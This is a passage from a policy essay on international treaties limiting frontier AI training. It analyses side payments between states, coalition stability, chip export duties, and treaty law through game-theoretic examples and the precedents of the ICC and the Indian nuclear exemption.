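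The two states may well disagree about their chances of winning. If the laggard put its own chance at 40% while the leader still put its own at 80%, the laggard would pay at most 0.36, which leaves a little room for a deal. If the laggard put its chance at 50%, it would pay at most 0.20 and there would be no deal. An overconfident leader can also prevent a deal. If it believed it had a 90% chance of winning and that the risk of catastrophe was only 5%, it would ask for 0.71, which is more than a laggard with the original beliefs could pay. Trump's claim of a lead of at least a year is therefore a problem for negotiators even if it's mistaken.

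The example also depends on treating losing the race as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more. If losing is worth 0.5, the value of racing rises to 1.36 for the leader and 0.64 for the laggard, and the only payment both would accept is 0.36. If losing were worth any more than that, a deal would be impossible unless the states cared about risk.

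States probably do care about risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China share future resources before either knows who will dominate. The winner of a race gets 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each state values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the race is worth as much to each state as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Both prefer the equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. By the same arithmetic, a leader with an 80% chance should accept any guaranteed amount above about 1,600 units, whereas the leader in the earlier example, with the same odds, turned down an equal share.

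So a government's willingness to take risks may matter as much as the size of its lead, and outsiders have no good way to measure that willingness. Forethought's example also suggests negotiating early, because the gains from a deal shrink as the winner becomes obvious. But the power shift problem applies too, because a leader that later became sure of winning could break the deal.

### Why a large coalition may not hold

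When there are many states, one that keeps training while the others stop may do better than it would in either the race or the agreement. Economists worked out this problem for pollution treaties in the 1990s.

Suppose that each of ten states loses 2.5 by holding back, and that its restraint makes every state, itself included, safer by 1. If all ten hold back, each is 7.5 better off than if none did. But a state that leaves regains 2.5 and loses only the 1 from its own restraint, so it ends up with 9. States keep leaving until three remain, each of which is 0.5 better off than with no agreement. These three stay because if one left, restraint would no longer be worth it for the other two, and they would stop as well.

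Barrett (1994) found this pattern more generally in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In his models, an agreement that has to enforce itself can keep many members only when cooperation would achieve little more than no agreement at all.

The three remaining states could pay a fourth to join, but each of them would still gain by leaving. The fourth has 3 as an outsider and would have 1.5 as a member, so it would need a payment of 1.5. Its restraint is worth 1 to each of the three, so each can contribute 0.5 and still gain 0.5. After paying, each of the three would have 1, but could have 3 by leaving while the others carried on. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) similarly concluded, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, that members can use their own gains to pay for a larger coalition only if at least some of them commit not to leave.

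Frontier training differs from pollution in ways that could make a coalition more stable. A country that keeps polluting only partly undoes the others' efforts, whereas a single unrestrained developer might cause the catastrophe that the agreement is meant to prevent. If the ten states were safer only when all ten held back, any state that left would lose everything it had gained from the agreement, so all ten would stay. But this also lets every state capable of frontier training threaten to wreck the agreement unless the others pay it. A coalition that controls the chip supply can also penalize states that stay out by denying them chips, as the MIRI draft intends, whereas no country can withhold a stable climate from a polluter.

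Most dependent states couldn't train a frontier model anyway. If they took advantage of others' restraint, they would most likely do it by skipping the inspections or by hosting a developer that wants to escape them.

### What one state can give another

A side payment's value matters, but it also matters whether the giver can stop the payment after a breach and whether it would help the recipient to race if the agreement collapsed.

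| Side payment | Can the giver stop it or take it back? | Would it help the recipient to race later? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments but not recover past ones | Yes, because money buys chips and researchers |
| Chips | It can stop deliveries, but recovering chips is hard unless they sit in a facility it can reach | Yes, directly |
| Access to models over the internet | Yes, within minutes | Only a little, though the recipient could use a model's answers to train its own |
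| Shared knowledge | It can stop sharing but not take knowledge back | Yes, because it lets the recipient do more with each chip |
| Protection | Yes, though at some cost to its reputation | Not directly |

Model access looks ideal to the giver because the giver keeps control of it, but that control worries the recipient. Anton Leicht, who has co-written a proposal for exporting American AI to allies, describes three dangers for states that import AI. The supplier may raise prices once customers depend on it. It may cut back supply when it wants its computing power for something else, and states can't stockpile AI capability the way they stockpile oil. In the worst case, it may switch off access entirely, although this would ruin its reputation as a supplier for a long time.

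Leicht recommends that dependent states buy from several suppliers, have enough chips at home to run imported models, and keep a weaker home-grown or allied model in reserve. He also recommends "compute for access" deals, in which governments and developers combine investment in data centres with guaranteed use of the best models. A dependent state could ask for such a deal in return for joining a training agreement. But chips that run models can often train them too, so inspectors would have to monitor the data centres.

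### Technology in return for restraint

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and also helps countries use nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up trying to overtake it.

The argument rests on a formal model of two states. In each period, either state can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery. Every discovery is useful immediately, and any of them might be the breakthrough to "transformative AI", which ends the race. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or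 the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends for good.

The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting.

Whether they agree to this depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are.

- If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a race can be avoided when the laggard is far enough behind. It may then give up even without receiving anything.
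- If their value is moderate, there may be a deal only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states accept it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader no longer takes it seriously enough to share.
- If they are worth a great deal, the states race whatever the gap.

The moderate case also requires high stakes. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in that example from 4 to 1, no gap of any size led to a deal, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to give something up to avoid one.

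Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology works. Suppose the leader pays every year, and the gap grows every year because only the leader is learning. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would drop out of the race even without payment, so the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and starts racing a little earlier, which leads the leader to stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, until neither has any reason to begin the deal. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. In Stafford and Trager's model, it has this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, while in other cases only cash works.

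The bargain can also hold when verification is poor. Stafford and Trager looked at one version where the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and another where the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. Only some deals collapsed. The laggard has less reason to cheat when accidents are likely to expose it, or when the breakthrough is so distant that years of secret research wouldn't be worth it.

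However, under this arrangement the leader keeps going until it reaches transformative AI and the laggard accepts that it will come second, so it isn't a limit on frontier training in the MIRI draft's sense. That might suit a state with no real hope of winning, but it would be remarkable for China to accept. The arrangement also does nothing about the danger that the leader loses control of what it builds. If the leader had to stop as well, it would soon have fewer new discoveries to share and would have to offer its existing models or something else. The leader makes the side payment here because only the laggard stops, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's game the laggard makes it because both states stop.

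The nuclear precedent gives the idea some support. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted the NPT as a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Many countries without such weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and from 1967 the two superpowers added promises of access to civilian technology. The final treaty obliges members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager report that Swango (2014) disagrees. Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping the states that renounced nuclear weapons, and points out that it also helped some states outside the treaty. Even so, the promise seems to have made states more willing to join.

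The main objection is that help with civilian technology can spread the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite several studies which found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. One of these studies also found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most large suppliers began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, which gave some countries a reason to sign.

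This objection is probably stronger for AI. A country with a power reactor still has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium before it has a bomb, and inspectors can look for the plants that do this. But a better training method improves harmless and dangerous models alike, and it makes every hidden chip in the recipient's territory more useful. Finished applications, access to models, and methods for securing models would be safer to share, though a state that hoped to catch up would value them less.

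### Rents from chips and from old models

A state that controls something scarce can offer it to others as a side payment or charge them for it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The owners and makers of AI chips already earn large rents. A training agreement would redistribute those rents and, in some places, create new ones.

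Under the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 operations, the largest legal training run would take about 280,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or roughly $560,000 at an invented rental price of $2 an hour. Almost any government could afford that run if it had approval, so nobody would earn much economic rent from new models. But people could keep using the much larger models trained before the ban, and no competitor could legally build an equal, so the agreement would protect the owners of those models from new competition for as long as it lasted.

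This makes access to old models an attractive side payment. The developer has already paid for the training, so providing access costs it only the computing power to run the model and the profit it could have made by charging more. Access might be worth far more than that to a dependent state. A leading state could promise access at cost and require its developers to provide it at that price. If developers could charge what they liked, they would collect much of the gain from an agreement that other states had given up their own AI ambitions to join.

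### The American share of H200 sales

The US government has already tried to take a share of the rent on chips. In December 2025 it said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, and it demanded 25% of the sales, according to *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026).

Legally, the "cut" is an import duty, and two documents from January 2026 together put it into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider exports of such chips from the United States to China case by case. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, and an independent laboratory must test a sample of each batch in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must pass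 through the United States on their way to China. When they enter the United States, the importer owes a 25% duty under the proclamation in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Chips for American data centres and some other domestic uses are exempt, and the importer can't reclaim the duty by exporting the chips again.

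The body of the proclamation mentions neither China nor a share of revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges an import duty instead. The figure of 25% of sales is therefore only an approximation, because the duty applies to the chip's value when it enters the country. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it for $30,000 (invented figures), the government would receive $5,000, or about 17% of the sale.

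Other terms of the export rule resemble those of a side agreement. For each type of chip, exports to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and they mustn't delay orders from American customers. Buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. But China promised no restraint in training in return, so the United States is charging for access rather than paying for restraint.

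It also hasn't brought in much money. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing had reason to hold back, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland.

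On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she didn't explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. If the duty had applied to all of those sales, the government would have collected $600 million, but the actual amount is unclear and may be much lower. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports.

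This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to secure China's participation in a training agreement by offering chips. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but their government valued it less because it didn't want to depend on an American supplier. The American offer was also easy to change because it rested on a presidential proclamation and an agency's licensing rule. Shipments started and stopped within a year of Trump's announcement. A recipient that expected this to happen again would value a ten-year promise of chips much less than ten years' supply.

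### Dependent states, alone or together

China could refuse the H200 partly because it makes its own chips. Most dependent states have no such alternative, and might hope to get better terms by negotiating as a group. Whether this works depends on what each state adds to the agreement.

Suppose that three dependent states are negotiating with a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition gains 6 if one of them joins, 9 if two do and 10 if all three do. Each state splits the value it adds evenly with the coalition. If the states negotiate separately, and each is treated as the last to join, each adds only 1 and gets 0.5. If they negotiate as a group and threaten to stay out together, they add the full 10 and get 5, or about 1.67 each.

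Now suppose the coalition gains nothing unless all three states join, perhaps because a developer could move to whichever one stayed out. Each state can then claim credit for the entire 10 and ask for 5. The three demands add up to 15, which the coalition won't pay. Here a joint negotiation gives each state less than it asked for but makes an agreement possible.

The first case seems closer to the position of most dependent states, because few of them have many chips or any realistic chance of frontier training. This suggests that they would gain by bargaining together. A few states might do better alone. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A coalition could hardly control the chip supply without Taiwan and the Netherlands, and these two might not want to share the advantage this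 gives them with countries that have little to contribute.

Writers on AI policy disagree about what a group of middle-sized countries should try to achieve. Abecassis and colleagues want them to pool their chips, researchers and data and train frontier models together. They argue that importing models leaves a country exposed to data theft, restrictions and bad terms of trade, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Leicht thinks these countries can't train frontier models and should use their positions in the supply chain to negotiate jointly for reliable imports. A training agreement would settle much of this disagreement by forbidding the joint frontier model. But threatening to build one would still be useful to the countries before they signed. A group that could plausibly reach the frontier has a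 better alternative to joining than its members do separately, so the coalition would have to offer it more.

Such a group would be difficult to hold together. The leading state could offer a generous supply of chips to the first country to leave, and no member would know whether another was about to accept. A government that needed American military protection might accept before learning what the others would do.

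## When a side agreement harms other parties, and what treaty law allows

Two governments negotiating a side agreement look after their own interests and need not consider anyone else's. Suppose the leading state lets a partner train above the limit in a training agreement, and in return the partner hosts the leading state's data centres on generous terms. In this invented example, the leading state gains 3, the partner gains 2, and a third state that has kept to the limit loses 8, because it now faces a stronger neighbour and a higher risk of an AI accident. The pair gains 5, but the three states together lose 3. Economists call the third state's loss a negative *externality*, a harm that a deal imposes on someone outside it.

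If the pair needed the third state's consent, they would have to compensate it with at least 8, but they have only 5 to share, so the deal would rightly fail. If the third state stood to lose only 4, the pair could compensate it and keep 1. A consent rule therefore blocks only deals that destroy value, as long as the third state asks for no more than it loses. But it might well ask for more, and if thirty states each had a veto, one of them could easily stop a harmless deal.

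Without a consent rule, the third state could try to pay the pair to give up the exemption. It would pay up to 8, and the pair would accept anything over 5. But the third state would then be paying for a limit it thought it had already secured, and other pairs might threaten new exemptions to get paid too. If the loss were instead split among sixteen states at 0.5 each, each state would prefer to let the others pay.

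### What trade negotiators learned

Trade agreements have a similar problem. A country that wins a tariff cut may later find it worth much less because its trading partner has made a better deal with another country. Bagwell and Staiger (2004) call this *bilateral opportunism* in *Multilateral trade negotiations, bilateral opportunism and the rules of GATT/WTO*. They study a home country that buys one good from two foreign countries and sells them another. They start from tariffs that are efficient, meaning that no government can do better without another doing worse. Any deal that benefits two of the countries must then hurt the third.

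Without rules, the home country and its partner can always make a deal that benefits them at the third country's expense. Forbidding the home country to raise its tariff on the third country doesn't prevent this, because the pair can achieve it by cutting the tariffs they charge each other.

World trade rules contain two principles that might help. One is equal treatment, usually called the *most-favoured-nation* rule, which requires a tariff cut for one member to apply to all. The third country then also gets the home country's tariff cut, but it can still end up worse off, because when the partner cuts its own tariff, it buys more of the home country's exports and drives up their price for the third country.

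The other principle, *reciprocity*, requires each side's imports to grow by the same value as its exports, measured at existing prices. If the partner sells 50 units of its good for 100 units of the home country's good, the exchange rate is 2 to 1. If it then sells 60, reciprocity requires that it receive 120, which keeps the rate at 2 to 1. Reciprocity therefore fixes the price between the two countries, but the home country could still charge the third country a different tariff and so trade with it at a different price.

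Reciprocity keeps the pair's exchange rate at 2 to 1, and equal treatment gives the third country the same rate, so together the two principles leave that country unaffected.

Because governments apply both principles loosely in practice, World Trade Organization members can also fall back on a complaint that another member's action has deprived them of market access they had negotiated. The action need not have broken any rule, but the member complaining must not have been able to reasonably anticipate it. The European Community made this kind of complaint about parts of a US-Japanese agreement on semiconductors. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, such complaints alone would stop every opportunistic deal, but they think complaints would be a cumbersome way to deal with such a common problem. The model has only two goods and leaves out how the third country might retaliate.

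A state that joins an AI training agreement early faces the same timing problem. It can't know what exemptions the leading state will later give to others, so it may offer less restraint or demand more in return. The remedy works less well for AI because the third state's loss comes from accidents and military threats, which no rule about balanced trade can hold constant.

Equal treatment would work for access to chips, because a state could claim any better price that the leading state later offered to someone else. Equal treatment for exemptions from the training limit might spread the damage. If the third state received the same exemption and gained 2 from it, it would still be 6 worse off than before, and everyone else would face one more state training above the limit. The leading state might foresee this, however. If it would gain 3 from the first exemption but lose 4 from the second,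 it would do better to grant neither.

### Secret offers and public threats

So far the third state has been outside the deal, but states that sign can lose too. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) studies one party that makes offers to many others, each of whom cares what the rest agree to. In one example, a supplier sells to two competing firms. If both buy the quantity that maximises their total income, each firm's output is worth 8 (in rescaled numbers). Once the first firm has bought its share, the supplier and the second firm can gain by secretly agreeing that the second firm will buy 50% more. The price falls, and the second firm's output is then worth 9 and the first firm's only 6. The first firm should expect this and offer less from the start, so a supplier that can't commit to refusing such deals may also lose.

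A leading state could do the same with chips or protection, by promising one ally priority over its neighbours and then quietly promising the same priority to one of those neighbours.

Publishing every offer prevents this trick, but it lets the party making the offers gain by making refusal worse, because that party has to give each recipient only as much as the recipient would get by refusing. If each signature hurts those who haven't signed, the offering party will sign up more recipients than is good for the group. Segal finds that secrecy can produce the better result when contracts hurt those who refuse more than those who accept. If the offering party can attach any conditions it likes, it can reach the outcome with the highest total value while threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available, but the leading state would then collect most of the gains.

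Segal assumes that contracts are enforceable and that money can make up for any loss, but neither is safe to assume between states. His framework does extend to security, and he gives the example of selling a nuclear weapon, which affects other nations as well as the buyer.

### Why free side payments may not help

Payments between states may not fix these problems. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without transaction costs will agree on an efficient outcome. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that this can fail even when everyone knows all the payoffs and a court enforces every promise. The paper's example concerns contributions to a public good, but it applies equally well to restraint in AI. In each cell below, the first number is the first state's payoff.

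| | Second state holds back | Second state trains |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **First state trains** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without payments, each state does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train and end up with 0. If each promises to pay the other 2 for holding back, holding back becomes the best choice for both, and each ends up with 2.

However, the first state can do better by changing its promise while the second state's promise stands. It offers the second state slightly more than 1 for each state that holds back, including the first state itself. The first state would now have to make an extra payment if it held back, so it trains. The second state holds back alone, because the payment just covers its loss. The first state ends up with almost 3, the second with almost nothing, and the total falls from 4 to 3. The second state could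 do the same, so the sensible pair of promises doesn't last.

For games with two players, Jackson and Wilkie prove that an outcome can last only if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if it alone could make promises. In this example, the players would need 3 each, or 6 in total, but the best available total is 4. They also give an example in which two players lose an efficient outcome once side payments become possible.

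These results depend on the rules of bargaining. Jackson and Wilkie let players announce their promises simultaneously, and they report that results come closer to efficiency with three or more players. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain kind. But *The Formation of Networks with Side Payments* (Bloch and Jackson, 2004) finds many settings in which only inefficient networks can form if players may pay only for their own links. A state that can't pay two others to abandon their side agreement is in roughly the same position as those players.

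No court reliably enforces states' promises, so states lack the condition most favourable to side payments. But they can negotiate all the payments together in one text instead of each announcing its own. Jackson and Wilkie expect that where free bargaining fails, institutions will appear, such as limits on which side contracts are allowed or binding third-party adjudication.

### Keeping Americans from the International Criminal Court

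In 2002 the United States began asking other governments, one at a time, to promise that they would not surrender its nationals to the International Criminal Court (ICC) without its consent. The United States had not joined the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, which took effect that July. Its requests relied on article 98(2) of the treaty, which bars the Court from demanding a surrender that would make a state break an agreement requiring the consent of the country that sent the suspect. Many of the treaty's supporters thought the clause covered only existing agreements about people sent abroad officially, such as soldiers at foreign bases, but the American drafts usually covered all US nationals.

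The US Congress backed the campaign with a law that cut off military aid to ICC members, except NATO countries and certain other allies. The president could waive the cut for a government that signed. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to about 35 countries, and from late 2004 Congress put some economic aid at risk too.

Just over 100 governments signed. Campaigners for the Court counted more than fifty that publicly refused, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, and some of those that refused lost aid. In September 2002 the European Union objected that an ICC member would break its obligations by signing the American draft, but it allowed its own members to negotiate narrower agreements.

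The United States gained some protection for its nationals, and the governments that signed kept their aid. The agreements harmed potential victims, who might find a suspect out of the ICC's reach, and other ICC members that wanted the same rule for everyone. The campaign also hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American armed forces, and in 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the aid cuts to shooting oneself in the foot. Congress lifted the restrictions on military aid between 2006 and 2008.

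The Court still grew from 76 members in mid-2002 to more than 120. Its judges have not yet had to decide whether one of these agreements lets a member refuse to surrender an American, so nobody knows how much the agreements limit the Court's reach.

### The exemption for India

The United States needed many governments to agree at once when it sought an exemption for India from nuclear export rules. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports, had generally refused to supply states other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless all their nuclear facilities were open to international inspection. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change this. India would put its civilian facilities under inspection, including 14 of its 22 power reactors, and continue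 its moratorium on nuclear tests. The United States would open civilian nuclear trade with India and ask the other suppliers to do the same.

The group decides by consensus, so each of its 45 members had a veto. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, and several members wanted supplies to stop if India tested again. They gave way in September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and a public statement by India's foreign minister reaffirming the moratorium. The exemption did not automatically end supplies if India tested again. The United States and India signed their nuclear trade agreement the next month.

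India could import uranium from several countries without giving up its nuclear weapons. Critics pointed out that this left more of its own uranium free for military use. The United States gained a closer relationship with India, but American companies got much less business than they had hoped for, partly because an Indian law exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident. By 2025 no American company had built a power reactor in India under the agreement.

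Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. China then agreed to build two more reactors there, arguing that a deal made before it joined the group already covered them. Other members doubted this. From 2009 Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons, citing the Indian exemption among its reasons. Its leaders might have blocked the talks anyway, since Pakistan had less of this material than India and wanted to catch up.

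The exemption weakened the wider regime but did not end it. No state left the NPT over it, and the suppliers kept their rule for everyone else. But NPT members had agreed in 1995 that new nuclear supplies should require full inspections, and many of them saw a state that had refused to join the treaty receive the supplies they had accepted inspections to get.

The consensus rule protected only governments inside the group. Pakistan, the state with most to fear from a larger Indian arsenal, had no vote. A training agreement that required its members to approve exemptions would have the same gap if the state most at risk were outside it. Exempting Pakistan as well would hardly have been better, because it would have further weakened the rule India was exempted from.

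### Drawing a coalition away one by one

A coalition of middle powers might try to restrain AI development before the United States and China agree to do so. The ICC campaign is the closer precedent for such a coalition, because each member would face American or Chinese pressure separately.

In a simple example, three middle powers form a coalition that works as long as at least two of them stay. While it works, each remaining member gets 4, and a member that leaves gives up its 4. Breaking the coalition is worth 10 to the leading state, which approaches the three members one at a time and makes each answer public.

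If the first country refuses, the leading state can pay each of the other two slightly more than 4 to leave. That costs it just over 8, which is less than 10, so the coalition collapses and the first country gets nothing. Expecting this, the first country accepts a token payment. The second country then does the same, because if it refuses, the leading state can pay the third slightly more than 4 to leave. The leading state has broken the coalition for almost nothing, the middle powers have lost about 12 in total, and the four countries together are 2 worse off.

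Segal notes a similar result from his work with Michael Whinston on companies that sign customers to exclusive contracts. When customers decide in sequence, the only equilibrium may be one in which the company shuts out a competitor at no cost.

The ability to treat countries differently matters a great deal here. If the leading state had to make all three the same offer at the same time, only an offer above 4 each would be sure to break the coalition, and the total, more than 12, wouldn't be worth it. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that the effects of having to offer everyone the same terms depend on whether recipients become more eager to accept when others accept. In this example they do, because a coalition that has lost members is worth less to those who remain.

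Real coalitions are less fragile than this one. More than fifty governments turned down the American request on the ICC, and the Court could survive losing the cooperation of those that accepted on one narrow matter. A coalition on AI would be more vulnerable if it relied on a few members, such as the Netherlands for its chip-making machines. If each middle power believed that membership was worth 11, because uncontrolled AI could end its independence, the leading state would not offer enough to win over even one of them. Penalties for leaving could also change the calculation, but only if the remaining members would impose them.

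### Side agreements between members

The main rules on side agreements are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in January 1980. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Under Article 41, some members of a treaty may agree to change it between themselves if the treaty provides for the change. If the treaty neither provides for the change nor prohibits it, the change must pass two tests.

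- It must not affect the other members' rights under the treaty or the performance of their obligations.
- It must not concern a provision that is essential to the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

The members concerned must also notify the others of what they intend, unless the treaty provides for the change and waives notice.

States can have good reasons to use this rule. *Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties only*, a commentary on article 41, explains that amending a treaty with many members is extremely difficult, and that some members may want higher standards or closer relations among themselves.

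The exemption that leaves the third state worse off by 8 would almost certainly fail both tests. Each member accepts the training limit because the others do, so exempting one affects what the others receive. The limit is also the main purpose of the agreement. But many side agreements that could hurt someone don't change the treaty.

| Side agreement between two members | Likely position under article 41 |
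|---|---|
| One may train above the limit | Not allowed, unless the training agreement provides for it |
| Both accept a lower limit of 10^23 operations | Allowed, since nobody else loses a right |
| One supplies the other with chips for ten years, for use in monitored facilities | Article 41 doesn't apply, because the treaty stays the same |
| One promises never to support penalties against the other | Doubtful if the treaty obliges members to enforce it, and probably lawful if enforcement is optional |

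The last of these could do as much harm as an open exemption, because the partner could break the limit without fearing the leading state's response. A lawyer might still conclude that the pair had not changed the multilateral agreement's text.

Failing the tests doesn't make a side agreement void. Article 30 deals with successive treaties on the same subject. If all the states belong to both treaties, the later one prevails where the two conflict. If some belong to only one, any two states follow the treaty they have in common. Suppose the partner never joined the training agreement, and the leading state has promised it the chips for a forbidden training run. The leading state must supply the chips to keep the side agreement, but it owes the third state a duty under the training agreement to withhold them. It has to break one of these promises and bear responsibility for the breach, but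 article 30 doesn't determine which promise it should break.

The remedies are weak as well. After a serious breach, a member that is specially affected may suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault. Suspension lifts the limit between them, which is little use to a third state that could never train a frontier model and wants the limit kept. That state could demand that the breach stop and ask for reparation, but a court could hear the case only if both sides had accepted its jurisdiction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a training agreement whose members can't shut down each other's AI infrastructure. Finke expects the great powers in it to comply mainly because a breach would damage their reputation. They would avoid that damage for as long as a side agreement stayed secret.

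A harmful side agreement might give members a reason to leave. Under article 62, a state may sometimes withdraw from a treaty after an unforeseen, fundamental change in circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members' AI. If the leading state caused this by supplying the outsider in breach of the training agreement, it couldn't cite the change to withdraw, but the other members might be able to.

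### States that never signed

Under article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. Under article 35, a duty binds that state only if it accepts the duty in writing. A right is easier to create, because under article 36 the members need only intend to confer it, and the outside state is presumed to assent until it indicates otherwise.

The United States and China therefore couldn't use a treaty between themselves to forbid Brazil from training a frontier model. They could promise Brazil access to chips, and Brazil might then have a legal right to that access, at least if the text made clear that they intended to give it one. But they might still break the promise ten years later. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of such promises to share AI's benefits among the main obstacles to AI agreements.

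Articles 34 to 36 protect states outside a treaty from obligations under it, but not from harm. If the third state in the first example had stayed out of the training agreement, it would have no complaint under these articles about its loss of 8. It couldn't rely on article 41 either, which concerns the rights of other members. It would need some other rule of international law, such as the ban on the threat or use of force, and a neighbour doesn't obviously break any such rule by having a larger AI model.

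### Registration and non-binding promises

Under article 102 of the UN Charter, UN members must register every treaty with the UN secretariat, which publishes it. The penalty for not registering is mild. No party may invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but the treaty still binds its parties, as the ICJ confirmed in 1994 in a case between Qatar and Bahrain. Two states that want to keep a side agreement secret may not plan to invoke it before a UN body anyway.

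States can also avoid article 102 by making a political promise, which creates no legal obligation. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, states that it is not eligible for registration. The legal status of the Budapest Memorandum is less clear. Ukraine registered it with the UN in October 2014, months after Russia took Crimea, but in 2013 an American embassy had described the parallel memorandum with Belarus as not legally binding. The states' intention matters more than the title, so a "memorandum" can be a treaty and a signed "agreement" may not be.

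A political promise can't change the obligations in a training agreement. If the leading state told its partner informally that it would overlook a forbidden training run, the partner would still break the treaty by carrying out the run. The promise could still do as much damage as a formal exemption, and the partner would have no legal claim if the leading state changed its mind.

A government can also bind itself by making a public declaration. In 1974 the ICJ held that France was legally obliged to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had publicly said it would. The court looked at whether France intended to be bound, and did not require any other state to accept the promise or give anything in return. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, added in 2006 that such a declaration must be clear and specific, that any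 doubt counts against a binding obligation, and that a state may not revoke it arbitrarily.

An American president might therefore bind the United States by publicly declaring that it would never use AI to attack another country's electricity grid. The understanding on human control of weapons that Bessent described after Shenzhen is much less likely to be binding. An oral agreement can bind states, but neither government has indicated that it meant to accept a legal duty. Even if a declaration is binding, a court may never rule on it, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general compulsory jurisdiction.

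### What Congress must be told

The United States has made non-binding promises a little harder to hide. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the government to report binding international agreements to Congress. A law passed in December 2022 extended this requirement to some non-binding instruments, starting in September 2023. The State Department must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of these instruments, with the text of each and the legal authority for it.

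An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. Instruments with foreign companies and other private bodies can qualify too. When the government hands over the main text, it must include as part of that text any side letter made at the same time, whatever the letter is called. It later publishes the instruments on the department's website, with exceptions that include classified material.

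The State Department would probably have to send Congress any written promise it made to overlook a partner's training run. But the rule exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, the bodies most likely to promise military help or shared intelligence. An oral understanding probably does not count as an instrument either. The third state has no right to see what Congress receives, and might learn of a classified promise only through a leak.

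## Assurances that AI developers give to governments

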